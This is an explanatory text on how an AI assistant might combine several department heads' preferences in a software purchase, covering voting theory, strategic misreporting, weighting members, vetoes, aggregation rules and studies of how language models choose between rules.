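Perhaps a cleverer rule would make honesty the best policy. Allan Gibbard proved that this is impossible under quite general conditions. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, considered any procedure that turns people's actions, such as ballots or scores, into a single outcome. The theorem applies when:

- at least three outcomes are possible;
- chance plays no part in the procedure;
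- members may have any preferences over the outcomes.

Under these conditions, either one member can dictate the outcome or at least one member has no dominant strategy for some set of preferences. A dominant strategy is an action that serves a person at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. This means that in any voting scheme with three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, a voter can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences. The total-score rule has three possible winners and no dictator, so the result applies to it as long as the assistant doesn't break ties by lot.

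Dropping a condition helps but has drawbacks. With only two bids left, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie, but members can still fight over which bid to eliminate first. Allowing chance adds a few more options. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that an honest procedure based on rankings must be a lottery over schemes that either let only one person affect the outcome or allow only two outcomes. If the procedure must also never choose an option when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody, it has to be a lottery that picks one person to decide. The company could draw one department head's name from a hat and buy that person's favorite, which would give C a two-thirds chance, but few finance departments would approve a purchase made that way.

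The theorem doesn't show that members will lie in any particular purchase. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons people may not manipulate a vote even when they could. Ignorance is the easiest of these for an assistant to remove by accident. If the assistant shows members a running total, Finance can see how many points C needs. Even without a running total, a member who can guess the others' scores could ask a private chatbot to work out the best false report.

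### Learning from choices that cost something

Gibbard's theorem assumes that members care only about the outcome, so a false report has no downside in itself. If it did, members might do better by being honest. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea for machines that serve several people, and a second paper with the same main title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extended it. A simple version of the game works as follows.

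1. Each person knows how much each option is worth to them, but the machine does not.
2. Each person chooses an option for themselves and gets whatever that option is worth to them.
3. The machine sees the choices and infers each person's preferences from them.
4. The machine makes one choice for everybody, aiming for the highest total value.

A person may be tempted to choose badly in step 2 in order to mislead the machine in step 4. What person $i$ cares about is

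$$\beta R_i(\text{own choice}) + R_i(\text{machine's choice})$$

where $R_i$ is the value of an option to that person and $\beta$ is how much their own choice matters compared with the machine's.

To see the effect of $\beta$, suppose that the machine in step 4 picks the bid that most members chose and breaks ties at random. The other two members have chosen A and B. If Finance honestly chooses C, the result is a three-way tie, which is worth (2 + 5 + 6)/3, or about 4.33, to Finance on average. If Finance pretends to prefer B, then B wins, which is worth 5, so Finance gains about 0.67 by lying. But Finance is also left with B as its own choice, which is worth 5 instead of 6, so it loses $\beta \times 1$. Finance therefore does better by choosing honestly whenever $\beta$ is greater than two-thirds.

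Fickinger and colleagues consider every way a person in this kind of three-person vote could divide a total value of 1 among three options. The person could have a reason to lie in a third of these cases when $\beta$ is 0, and in a ninth when $\beta$ is 1.

A game is "collegial" when people get a large enough share of the benefits through their own actions. In a sufficiently collegial game, choosing honestly is a dominant strategy for everyone, even with more than two options and no dictator. This does not contradict Gibbard, because people now care about their own choices as well as the final outcome. A complete guarantee is demanding, though. If values are whole numbers from 0 to 10, $\beta$ must be greater than 10 to cover every possible rule. Repeated choices can also provide the guarantee, but under the voting rule in the earlier paper by Fickinger and colleagues, the same scale would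 require each person to make 21 choices for themselves before the machine makes one. In a small simulated world in the second paper, a strategic participant had an incentive to be honest only when $\beta$ was above about 100. A computer found that participant's best lie very quickly, so it isn't safe to assume that lies are hard to work out.

Honest choices can also leave out the most useful information. Fickinger and colleagues give an example in which three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it for themselves. They propose rewarding a person only the first time they pick each option, so that impatient people work down their lists from best to worst. The machine then learns each person's ranking but not how strongly they feel, and its choice can fall well short of the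 best total.

A single large purchase fits these assumptions badly. The company will buy one support system, so Support can't run A while Finance runs C. Even if the sellers offered each department a month's trial followed by a three-year contract, $\beta$ measured by time alone would be 1/36, far below the two-thirds that would keep Finance honest in the example. For Finance it would be close to zero, because its staff don't answer customers' messages and would hardly notice which product they were trying.

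The method suits small, repeated purchases better. Each of the five cafés in the buying cooperative has to sell the beans it orders, so its past orders are good evidence of what it wants. Even there, the worst-case guarantee would require 21 weeks of separate orders before one week of joint buying, or 21 years before a one-year contract, although a much shorter period would deter most lies. In the software purchase, the assistant can still look for choices that require somebody to give something up. If support agents try all three products and keep going back to A when they have a long queue of messages, that is better evidence than a score of 10 from their boss.

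### Practical remedies

A common suggestion is to give each member a fixed budget of points. A member with 100 points can raise C only by taking points from A or B. If all three heads divide their points in proportion to their true scores, A wins by about 107 to 104. But if Finance puts all 100 of its points on C, C wins by about 158 to 92. Fickinger and colleagues note that Gibbard's theorem still holds when everyone's values must add up to the same total. A point budget mainly stops members from giving high scores to everything. It probably works better when it covers many decisions, because points used on the support software can't be used on the next purchase.

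Rankings prevent members from exaggerating how strongly they feel because they record only the order of preference. They therefore also omit real differences in strength. Security's one-point preference for C over A counts as much as Finance's four-point preference, and as much as Support's seven-point preference for A over C. Members can still lie about the order, for example by putting a second choice first when their favorite has little chance.

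When the question is an amount, such as how much to spend, it is better to take the middle answer, provided each member has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Suppose three members want to spend $60,000, $80,000 and $130,000. The middle answer is $80,000, and the third member gains nothing by asking for $500,000 because the middle answer would stay the same. But this doesn't work for three products that differ in price, security and ease of use, because they don't line up on a single scale.

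The company could also ask members to pay for the option they prefer. Support, for example, could cover the extra cost of A from its own budget. But willingness to pay is a poor measure of preference when people have unequal wealth, as Fickinger and colleagues say of costly voting in general. A department with money left over in December would seem to have a strong preference even if it had a weak one.

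Whether members answer together or in turn also makes some difference. *Polarization in Group Interactions* (Iyer and Yoganarasimhan, 2018) models people who want to move the group's average toward their own view but also dislike misstating that view. When two people's views are far apart, collecting their answers at the same time produces a more moderate result than letting them speak in turn, because neither can respond to the other. When their views are similar, speaking in turn works better. Support and Finance are far apart on A, so the assistant should close the scoring before showing either of them the other's numbers.

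The same model suggests why asking for reasons may be the best remedy for a single purchase. In it, when two people answer at the same time, someone who cares equally about honesty and the result states a position 20% further from the middle than their true one. Someone who cares four times as much about honesty exaggerates by only about 6%. Asking for reasons may give people more cause to be honest, because a claim that A's price rises in the second year can embarrass the person who made it up, whereas a score of 0 is easy to send and can't be disproved. Checking such claims won't reveal how much Finance minds the price increase, so the assistant should treat the scores as rough even when every reason is true.

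## Deciding how much each member's preferences count

Even accurate scores don't determine how much each one should count. So far, each of the three heads has had a default weight of 1. It would be a mistake to base the weights on who usually gets their way, because a member's influence, meaning how far they move the group's decision, may differ from the weight they ought to have. For example, the purchasing officer may have a lot of influence as a gatekeeper, but the mandate gives her preferences no weight.

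### Measuring influence

The obvious way to find out who has influence is to ask the people involved. Silk and Kalwani (1980), in *Measuring Influence in Organizational Purchase Decisions*, tried this at 25 printing firms around Boston, only six of which had more than 100 employees. In each firm, interviewers questioned one manager and one person who worked with the printing plates. Both rated four positions, from general manager to press operator, on how likely each was to suggest a new brand of plates and how much influence each would have on comparing brands and on the final choice. Each person gave 12 ratings on a five-point scale.

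Taken as two groups, managers and users seemed to agree. Their median ratings were identical on seven of the 12 questions. But the manager and the user in the same firm gave the same rating in only 90 of 300 comparisons. Silk and Kalwani corrected for lucky matches with a standard coefficient:

$$\kappa = \frac{O - E}{1 - E}$$

Here $O$ is the share of firms in which the two people gave the same answer, and $E$ is the share expected by chance. If pairs agreed in 60% of firms when chance alone would produce 50%, $\kappa$ would be 0.2. Even when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to two categories, only half of the 12 coefficients were above 0.2. Each coefficient is uncertain because it is based on only 25 pairs, but the low agreement overall is striking because people in such small firms should have had a good view of how decisions were made.

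People in larger organizations agreed little better about who had influence. In one of the earlier studies that Silk and Kalwani reviewed, Patchen (1974) asked people who had been most influential in a purchase, and the number of names grew almost as fast as the number of people he asked. Spekman (1976) studied 52 purchases with about six informants each. Their median agreement about the purchasing agent's influence was 0.48 on an index from 0 to 1.

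Three of the eight studies in the review found that people rated their own position as more important than their colleagues did, which fits the pattern Johnston and Bonoma reported. The pattern wasn't clear in the printing firms, where, if anything, managers gave the platemakers and press operators more credit than these users gave themselves at two of the three stages. Self-ratings are still weak evidence. After reviewing 25 years of research in *Influences on organizational buying choice processes*, Kauffman (1996) recommended that the field rely on them less.

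In *The Effect of Perceived Personal Consequences on Participation and Influence*, McQuiston and Dickson (1991) measured influence only by colleagues' ratings. They surveyed 137 people at 55 firms that had bought equipment for weighing trucks. Each person reported how much blame or loss of status they would have expected if the equipment had turned out badly, and how much credit if it had turned out well. People who expected larger personal consequences had more influence. The relationship was fairly weak when the firm was recognizing that it needed the equipment (0.29, where 1 would be a perfect relationship) but very strong when it was comparing products and choosing one (0.91 and 0.92). All the firms had bought the same kind of product, and causation could run in both directions, since taking an active part in a decision also makes a person easier to blame.

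Research on couples points to other sources of influence. In *Models of cooperative group decision-making and relative influence* (Corfman and Lehmann, 1987), couples made a series of product choices together. The most consistent predictors of who got their way were how strongly each partner felt compared with the other and how their earlier decisions had turned out. *Longitudinal Patterns of Group Decisions* (Corfman, Steckel and Lehmann, 1990) found that when people felt equally strongly, those who had lost earlier decisions tended to win later ones, apparently because the group wanted to be fair. *A Spousal Joint Decision Making Exercise* (Ward, 2005) cites research from the 1970s in which the partner with the larger income was likely to be more dominant.

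A member may therefore have influence because they fear blame, care a great deal, lost last time or earn more than the others. Some people gain influence by controlling information, like the gatekeepers in a 1975 study by Pettigrew that Johnston and Bonoma describe. Caring more might justify giving a member's preferences more weight, but controlling information clearly doesn't.

### Why equal weights often predict well

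Although influence is so uneven, Wilson and Lilien's majority rule, which counted every member equally, predicted purchases better than a single informant did. Krishnamurthi (1988), in *Conjoint Models of Family Decision Making*, designed a finer comparison, using MBA students and their spouses who were choosing the student's next job. He tested how well three ways of combining each couple's preferences predicted the job the student took: a simple average, an average weighted by an estimate of each partner's influence, and a formula that used a measure of conflict between the partners.

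The influence-weighted average has less of an advantage than one might think. Under a weighted sum, the group prefers option $a$ to option $b$ when

$$w_1\big(x_1(a) - x_1(b)\big) + \dots + w_N\big(x_N(a) - x_N(b)\big) > 0$$

where $x_i$ is member $i$'s score and $w_i$ is that member's weight. If every member prefers $a$, every difference is positive, and no set of positive weights can change the result. Even with one dissenter, it can take a very lopsided set of weights to do so. Support prefers bid A to bid B by five points and Security by three, while Finance prefers B by three. Finance's weight would have to exceed 8/3, or about 2.7 times that of each colleague, before B overtook A.

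A and C are much closer. If Finance's weight is $f$ and the other two stay at 1, A scores $18 + 2f$ and C scores $12 + 6f$, so C wins when $f$ exceeds 1.5. B scores $10 + 5f$, which is always lower than C's score.

Correct weights would improve the prediction in a close contest like this, but badly estimated ones can make it worse. Suppose that Finance truly has 1.2 times the influence of each colleague. Equal weights would still correctly predict A, but an estimate of 1.6 would wrongly predict C. An error of that size would not be surprising, given how poorly people in the same firm agree about influence. A member who dominates one decision may give way in the next, so equal weights may also describe the whole series well even if they are wrong about each decision.

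Equal weights are likely to predict a committee's decisions poorly when members are sharply opposed and one of them has much more influence. They also fail when one member can refuse the purchase. Predicting decisions well wouldn't make equal weights fair, because a rule that perfectly predicted the committee's decisions would also predict its bad ones.

### Copying past decisions

A company could have its assistant learn the weights from past purchases. The assistant would take the members' scores for each purchase and look for the weights that best reproduce the company's choices. If the company had once chosen C from three bids with the scores in this example, the assistant might conclude that Finance's weight was above 1.5.

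The fitted weights would measure influence. Finance may have won because it understood the contract best, because its former head wore everyone down, or because the seller of A never got to give a demonstration. The weights would be the same in each case. If the assistant then used them to recommend a product, and the company followed its advice, the next round of training would include another win for Finance.

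This can happen without any training. An assistant given the minutes of past meetings and asked to "recommend what this committee would probably choose" will tend to reproduce whatever hierarchy it finds in them. It may also learn that members take turns and decide that Support is due a win. But the company is the principal here, and Support's losing an argument about printers last year has no bearing on whether bid A is the better software. Taking turns is more reasonable among friends, who may care more about staying friends than about any one vacation.

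Estimates of influence are still useful. If the minutes show that Security's objections have never changed a decision, the assistant should make sure somebody answers them this time.

### Four bases for weights

If the company can't weight members' preferences by their influence, it needs another basis. The main options are equality, formal authority, expertise and stake in the outcome.

Equal weights suit people with similar claims, such as the six friends choosing a vacation house. They are easy to explain, and nobody can gain influence by overstating their claim. It is harder to decide what should be weighted equally. For example, if the purchasing officer became a fourth voting member and gave the same scores as Finance, C would win by 24 to 22, the same result as doubling Finance's weight.

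People also use scales differently. Support's scores run from 3 to 10, while Security's run only from 5 to 9. If the assistant stretches each member's scores so that their worst bid gets 0 and their best gets 10, the totals become 17.5 for A, 10.4 for B and 20 for C. C then wins, although every head still has a weight of 1. Stretching the scores is fair if Security is just a cautious scorer, but it distorts them if Security cares less about which bid wins. Before deciding whether to stretch the scores, the assistant could ask each member what a 5 means to them.

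Formal authority works best when somebody controls the money or has to answer for the result. If Finance can refuse to sign a contract above a certain amount, the committee gains nothing by ignoring that power. But authority normally covers a particular subject, while a weight applies to every subject, so giving Finance more weight because it controls spending would also make its opinion of the screen layout count for more. A spending limit represents Finance's power more accurately. Yang and colleagues similarly keep authority rules separate from the weights in their formula. Tests in which an AI model must obey the highest-ranking user don't settle whether rank should determine weight, since rank is a poor guide to who knows most about the product.

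Expertise is most useful for questions that have a right answer. Security can judge how well each product protects customer data, the engineer can judge how hard it is to connect, and the support agents can judge how it handles a long queue. Having each of them judge the subject they know is better than giving Security a larger weight overall, because its overall score also includes guesses about subjects it knows less well. But the head of security may know exactly how A and C differ in protection and still have no special knowledge of whether the difference is worth $20,000 to the company. If experts also set the priorities, the company may end up with very secure software that nobody wants to use.

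The best argument for listening to the support agents is their stake in the outcome. Among the six friends, one who uses a wheelchair should have more say about stairs. But honest scores may already reflect a member's stake. Support prefers A to C by seven points partly because its staff will spend their days using the product. Doubling Support's weight for the same reason would count that stake twice.

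A member's personal stake can also conflict with the company's interests. Respondents to McQuiston and Dickson's survey thought they were more likely to be blamed for a bad purchase than credited for a good one. A member who expects this has a reason to prefer a safe product to a better one that carries some risk of embarrassment. Giving that member's preferences more weight because their job is at risk would make the committee more timid.

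The next table shows what happens if the company doubles the weight of the member whom each basis might favor.

| Basis | Member with double weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | None | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Authority over the budget | Finance | 22 | 20 | 24 |
| Expertise in data protection | Security | 28 | 20 | 27 |
| Stake in daily use | Support | 30 | 20 | 21 |

Only authority over the budget changes the winner. For this purchase, the company should start with equal weights for the three heads and deal with the other considerations more directly. Finance can set a spending limit, the experts can check the facts, and the agents can try the products. The company then needs unequal weights only if there is still a good reason for them that these measures don't cover.

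Ideally, the members would have agreed on weights before they scored anything. Now that they know the scores, an argument about weights is effectively an argument about which bid should win. Security and Finance both prefer C, so both would benefit from raising Finance's weight, and they would probably win a majority vote on the weights. If the heads can't agree, the chief executive could set the weights without looking at the scores.

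### Testing whether the weights matter

The assistant can often avoid much of this argument over weights by checking whether they affect the choice. It changes one member's weight at a time, keeping the others at 1, and finds the point at which a different bid wins.

| Member | Weight at which C overtakes A |
|---|---|
| Support | Below 0.71 |
| Security | Above 3 |
| Finance | Above 1.5 |

The assistant should then ask whether a reasonable person could defend a weight beyond that threshold. Tripling Security's weight would be hard to justify when its scores for A and C differ by only one point. A weight of 1.6 for Finance is much easier to defend, so the assistant should not present A as the clear winner.

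Changing one weight at a time can miss combinations. If Finance's weight rises to 1.3 and Support's falls to 0.85, C wins, though neither change would be enough alone. All the combinations in which A beats C satisfy one condition:

$$7w_{\text{Support}} > w_{\text{Security}} + 4w_{\text{Finance}}$$

The numbers in it are the gaps between the members' scores for the two bids. A computer can also try every way of dividing 100% of the weight among the three heads. If all divisions are equally likely, A wins about 56% of the time, C 44%, and B 0.1%. B can win only if Security has less than one-fifteenth of Support's weight, so no plausible set of weights makes B the winner under the total-score rule. The 56% shows only that the choice between A and C depends heavily on the weights, not that A has a 56% chance of being the better product.

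New facts may affect the choice more than any change in the weights. If the seller of A agreed to a fixed price and Finance's score for A rose from 2 to 4, C would win only if Finance's weight exceeded 3, rather than 1.5. Asking the seller for a fixed price is likely to be more useful than debating whether Finance's weight should be 1.4 or 1.6.

The assistant could report all this to the heads in a few sentences:

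> With equal weights, A leads C 20 to 18. C would lead if Finance counted more than 1.5 times as much as each of the other two, or if Support counted less than about 0.7 times as much. B does not lead under any weights you have discussed. Finance's main objection to A is the second-year price increase, which nobody has yet asked the seller to remove.

### When a veto is better than a large weight

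Some concerns don't fit into a weighted sum. If a bidder stores customers' passwords without encrypting them, Security would want to stop the purchase however much the others liked the product, and a large weight is a clumsy way to do that.

The other two heads could together prefer the unsafe bid by as much as 20 points. If Security gave it a 0 and gave the best safe alternative a 5, Security's weight would have to exceed 4 to be sure of stopping it. But any weight above 3 lets Security decide the present purchase on a one-point preference for C, so a weight large enough to block the unsafe bid would also let Security decide ordinary questions of taste.

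With a veto, security could block a bid that fails a requirement and still have a weight of 1 when the committee compares the remaining bids. A veto suits cases where a bid is either acceptable or not, the harm would be hard to undo, and one member is clearly best placed to recognize it. It works poorly for price because a slightly higher price is usually only slightly worse, and the company can use the budget to enforce real limits.

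Vetoes can do damage if they are too broad or too common. If each head could block any bid they had scored below 4, Finance would block A and Support would block C. The company would be left with B, which has the lowest total. A member with an unlimited veto could also use it to bargain over something unrelated, such as next year's budget. And a head of security who expects blame for a data leak but no credit for faster replies to customers has a strong incentive to block too many bids.

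The company should therefore tie Security's veto to a short list of requirements that the heads agree on before they read the bids. To use the veto, Security would name the requirement and give its evidence in writing, and the chief executive could overrule the veto. It would also make it harder for a seller to get an unsafe product approved by winning over the other two heads. The three heads together or the chief executive would have to add the veto to the mandate, because it changes who can decide what.

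## Choosing a rule for combining preferences

Under the mandate, the three heads choose a bid "by a rule they have yet to agree on." The example has mostly used the total-score rule with equal weights, under which A wins with 20 points. Other bids win under other well-known rules, even with the same nine scores, so the choice of rule is a large part of the decision.

### Four rules and three winners

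The least-misery rule chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest score for A is Finance's 2, and the lowest for C is Support's 3. All three heads gave B a 5, so B wins even though nobody is keen on it. Because the rule ignores every score except each bid's lowest, a bid with scores of 10, 10 and 4 would also lose to B.

Under pairwise majority, the committee compares the bids two at a time, and the bid that more members prefer wins each comparison. Support and Security prefer A to B. Security and Finance prefer C to both A and B, so C beats each of them by two votes to one. Theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied voting in the eighteenth century.

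The Nash product, which the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining in 1950, starts from the fallback, meaning what happens if the group agrees on nothing. Here the company would keep its old support system. The assistant asks each head to score the old system too, subtracts that from the head's score for each bid, and multiplies the three gains:

$$N(a) = \big(x_1(a) - d_1\big)\big(x_2(a) - d_2\big)\big(x_3(a) - d_3\big)$$

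In this formula, $x_i(a)$ is member $i$'s score for bid $a$, and $d_i$ is that member's score for the fallback. The rule applies only to bids that leave nobody worse off than under the fallback. Multiplying the gains favors balanced ones. If two people gain 5 each, the product is 25, but if one gains 9 and the other gains 1, the product is 9.

Suppose Support and Security give the old system a 2 and Finance gives it a 1. Then A's product is 8 × 6 × 1 = 48, and A wins. If Finance also gives the old system a 2, A is no improvement for Finance, so A's product falls to zero and C wins narrowly.

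| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 20 | 15 | 18 | A |
| Least misery (lowest score) | 2 | 5 | 3 | B |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 1 | 0 | 2 | C |
| Nash product, fallback scores 2, 2, 1 | 48 | 36 | 35 | A |
| Nash product, fallback scores 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 27 | 28 | C |

The Nash product can depend heavily on small differences in how members rate the fallback. If Support and Security stay at 2, A wins when Finance scores the old system below about 1.3, B wins between about 1.3 and 1.5, and C wins above 1.5. Few people could say whether an old system deserves 1.2 or 1.4. Finance also prefers C, so it has a reason to give the old system a higher score, just as it had a reason to exaggerate its other scores.

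### Comparing one person's scores with another's

The rules depend on different assumptions about how one person's scores relate to another's. Suppose Finance is a harsh marker, and a more generous person with the same views would have given every bid 4 points more. The total-score rule would still choose A, because every total would rise by 4. Under least misery, however, A's lowest score would rise from 2 to 6, and A would win instead of B. Least misery therefore works only if Finance's 2 means a worse outcome than Support's 3.

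Suppose Support tends to use strong numbers, and a calmer person with the same views would have given each bid half as many points. With those halved scores, the total-score rule would choose C, with 16.5 points to A's 15. The rule counts a point from Support the same as a point from Finance.

The Nash product doesn't need that assumption. Halving all of Support's scores, for both the bids and the fallback, would halve every product and leave the winner the same. Pairwise majority doesn't require comparing scores between people either, since it uses only the order in which each member ranks the bids.

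*Assessing the Predictive Accuracy of Two Utility-Based Theories* (Eliashberg, LaTour and colleagues, 1986) calls it controversial to compare what an outcome is worth to different people. It is unclear how anyone would establish whether a dollar means more to a beggar than a million dollars to a billionaire. Yet people do seem to make such comparisons in practice. The paper cites, for example, a 1975 experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which bargainers compared what an outcome was worth to each of them.

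A company can make scores easier to compare by defining points on the scale before anyone uses it. For example, 2 could mean "no better than the present system" and 8 could mean "worth delaying another project for." Support and Finance would then be answering the same question, though they might not feel equally strongly when they both write 8. Every head's fallback score would also be 2 by definition, so if the scores for the bids stayed the same, the Nash product would choose C.

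### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Using only rankings avoids comparisons between people but causes other problems. Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow studied procedures that turn members' rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. He proved that no such procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the members have.
- The group's ranking is consistent, so a group that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C.
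- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how the members order those two.
- No single member dictates the group's ranking.

Pairwise majority can fail to give a consistent ranking. If Finance had given B a 7 instead of a 5, one majority would prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The company could still hold two votes in a row, but the order of voting would decide the purchase. If the heads voted on A and B first, A would win and then lose to C. If they started with B and C, B would win and then lose to A.

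The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, avoids such cycles but breaks the fourth condition. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, the heads' actual rankings give C 4 points, A 3 and B 2. Adding two bids that nobody would buy can change the winner. If Security and Finance rank them last but Support ranks them just above C, A wins. With five bids, first place is worth 4 points, and A gets 9 points against 8 each for B and C.

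Arrow's theorem applies only to procedures that use nothing but rankings. It doesn't show that every rule is equally bad, or that the rankings in a particular purchase will cause trouble, and the heads' rankings contain no cycle. The total-score rule can meet conditions like Arrow's because it uses the size of the scores, but this requires assuming that a point means the same from everyone. The Nash product doesn't need that assumption, but under it the group's order of A and C can depend on a third option, the fallback. This is why Finance's opinion of the old system could change the winner even though nobody had changed their mind about any bid.

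Arrow's theorem would hold even if everyone were perfectly honest. Gibbard's theorem, by contrast, is about members' reasons to misreport what they want.

### Which rules predict real decisions

A committee might find a rule easier to accept if groups already tend to follow it without being told to. Marketing researchers have looked for such a rule to predict what companies will buy. *Models of the multiperson choice process* (Choffray and Lilien, 1976) includes the group's decision in a model of how companies adopt capital equipment.

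Wilson and Lilien's study of 104 purchases seems to support majority rule, but the extra informants used in the majority model may explain much of that result. The comparison also doesn't show whether majority rule predicts better than total scores or least misery. In 1991, the same two researchers and David Wilson argued that the rule a buying center follows depends on the buying task and the risk involved. If they are right, no single rule will fit every purchase.

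Eliashberg and colleagues tested the Nash product on pairs of negotiators, recruiting 56 executives and 140 MBA students. In each pair, one person played a sales manager for a ski cap maker and the other played a retailer's buyer. Each pair had 20 minutes to agree on one of 45 combinations of price and quantity.

The researchers had already measured how much each person valued different levels of profit. They also set each negotiator's fallback by telling them how much profit to expect from dealing with another firm. In some pairs both expected $40,000, while in others one expected $65,000 and the other $25,000.

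They compared the Nash product with two formulas based on weighted sums. One simply added the two people's weighted utilities. The other included a term for equality:

$$U_G = K_1U_1 + K_2U_2 + K_eU_1U_2$$

Here $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the two people's utilities, $K_1$ and $K_2$ are their weights, and a larger $K_e$ means a stronger shared wish to end up about equally satisfied.

Both approaches predicted the agreements better than chance, and the Nash product did better than the weighted sums. However, the researchers got the weights by asking negotiators to divide 100 points of bargaining power between themselves and the other person. People are poor judges of influence, as the study of printing firms found, so inaccurate weights may have made the weighted sums predict worse. The comparison also favored the Nash product because the researchers had set the fallbacks themselves, whereas a company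 would have to ask its members about them.

A rule can predict better than the alternatives and still predict poorly. In *The Ability of Nash's Theory of Cooperative Games to Predict the Outcomes* (1986), Neslin and Greenhalgh had people act as buyers and sellers of television advertising time. They tested each pair's agreement separately and could reject the Nash solution for 57.8% of the pairs. The Nash solution may also have been wrong for some of the other 42%, because a test can easily fail to reject a wrong prediction when the measurements are rough. The setting also differs from a buying committee, since a buyer and a seller can walk away from each other more easily than two department heads can.

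*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978) compared many theories' predictions with the choices of experimental committees whose members had fairly fixed preferences. The most accurate prediction was consistently the core, meaning the options that no majority would abandon for another. In the software purchase, the core is C. Even when no such option existed, the committees' choices were less erratic than some theorists had expected. Results differed considerably between high and low stakes, so low-stakes experiments may be a poor guide to an expensive purchase.

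Later experiments were less favorable to the core. Salant and Goodstein (1990), in *Predicting Committee Behavior in Majority Rule Voting Experiments*, note that committees in past experiments often failed to choose the Condorcet winner. They designed a voting procedure in which strategic voters should always choose it, but their committees still often chose something else.

*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) describes an experiment that reused two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences but had committees make many decisions. Over time, their choices moved away from the core. Members may have been taking turns, as in the groups Corfman and colleagues studied, but other explanations are possible.

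All these committees had to use majority voting, so the experiments can help predict what happens after a company adopts majority rule, but they can't show that a committee would follow it without being required to. No rule has a good enough record for an assistant to tell the three heads that it is how groups like theirs decide.

### What AI models do when nobody has chosen a rule

An assistant asked to recommend a bid can pick a rule itself or ask the group which one to use. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested what language models do. Each of the 2,000 cases contained two people's ratings of the same five options. Half of the cases used random whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the rest used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. In 1,200 of the cases, the total-score and least-misery rules picked different options.

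Du wrote three versions of the request:

- **Left open:** the user asks for a joint recommendation and doesn't mention how to combine the preferences.
- **Kept by the user:** the user tells the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches lead to different choices.
- **Delegated:** the user lets the model choose a reasonable approach and asks it to explain the approach briefly.

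Three models answered every version of every case, producing 18,000 responses. The next table shows how often the models named a single choice when the two rules disagreed.

| Model | Left open | Kept by the user | Delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 100% |

The 0.08% is one response out of 1,200. When the user kept the choice, the models almost always explained which option each approach would lead to and asked which approach to use. The instruction also did little harm when both people had the same favorite. GPT recommended that option every time, Claude 98.5% of the time and Qwen 82.8%.

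The models differed more when the two people had different favorites but the total-score and least-misery rules agreed on an option. When the user kept the choice, Claude named an option in 65.3% of these cases, Qwen in 20.3% and GPT in 1.0%. GPT's low rate is defensible, since some other reasonable rule might pick a different option. A company that wants a recommendation whenever certain rules agree should therefore tell the assistant which ones.

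When left to choose the rule themselves, the models didn't choose alike. Where the total-score and least-misery rules disagreed, the share of choices that matched the total-score rule differed between models. Almost all the other choices matched least misery.

| Model | Random ratings, left open | Random ratings, delegated | Film ratings, left open | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
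| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

In one case, one person rated five options 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the other rated them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. When allowed to choose an approach, GPT and Qwen picked the third option, which had the highest total even though the first person rated it 1. Claude picked the fourth, which both people rated 4. A company that replaced one model with another could change how it settles disagreements without anyone noticing.

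When Du told the three models which rule to use, they got all 1,500 answers right, across 250 of the random cases and both rules. When Du didn't specify a rule, their choices were unstable. Repeating an identical request changed the choice in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 10.0% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude. When Du presented the same numbers as ratings of restaurants or trips, the choice differed from the original in about 14% to 18% of cases for GPT and Qwen, and 20% to 24% for Claude.

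Du deliberately included many cases in which the rules lead to different choices, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in real life. The cases were also much simpler than a software purchase, with two people, exact ratings and a single exchange. The delegated version included a request for an explanation, which may itself have affected the choices.

The results are still encouraging for the mandate, which tells the assistant to compare the bids but not name a winner until the heads agree on a rule. That instruction is close to Du's second version. Without it, the assistant would probably choose a rule for them.

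In Du's tests, one user could delegate the choice on behalf of both people. But if Support writes, "Use whatever method seems fair," the assistant shouldn't treat this as permission from Security and Finance.

### Larger groups and unreliable explanations

Du's cases had only ten ratings each. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) tested how well four smaller models apply a stated rule as the number of ratings grows. A company can run models of this size on its own computers, which helps keep members' preferences private. The researchers invented 1,000 groups with two, four or eight members and between 5 and 50 options.

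The best model, Phi4, was almost perfect up to 80 ratings, but all four models got worse from 100 ratings onward. In the groups with 50 options, Phi4 was right only 57% of the time. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised this to 85%. With 400 ratings, Phi4 was right 40% of the time when the prompt listed them by option, but only 16% when it listed them by person. Least misery was the hardest of the four rules tested, with an average accuracy of 58% across the models.

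The three heads have given only nine scores, but 14 people scoring eight bids would produce 112. Larger models would probably do better than the ones in this test, but a spreadsheet can apply any of these rules to thousands of ratings without error. So the assistant can collect the scores and the reasons behind them, and use ordinary software for the arithmetic.

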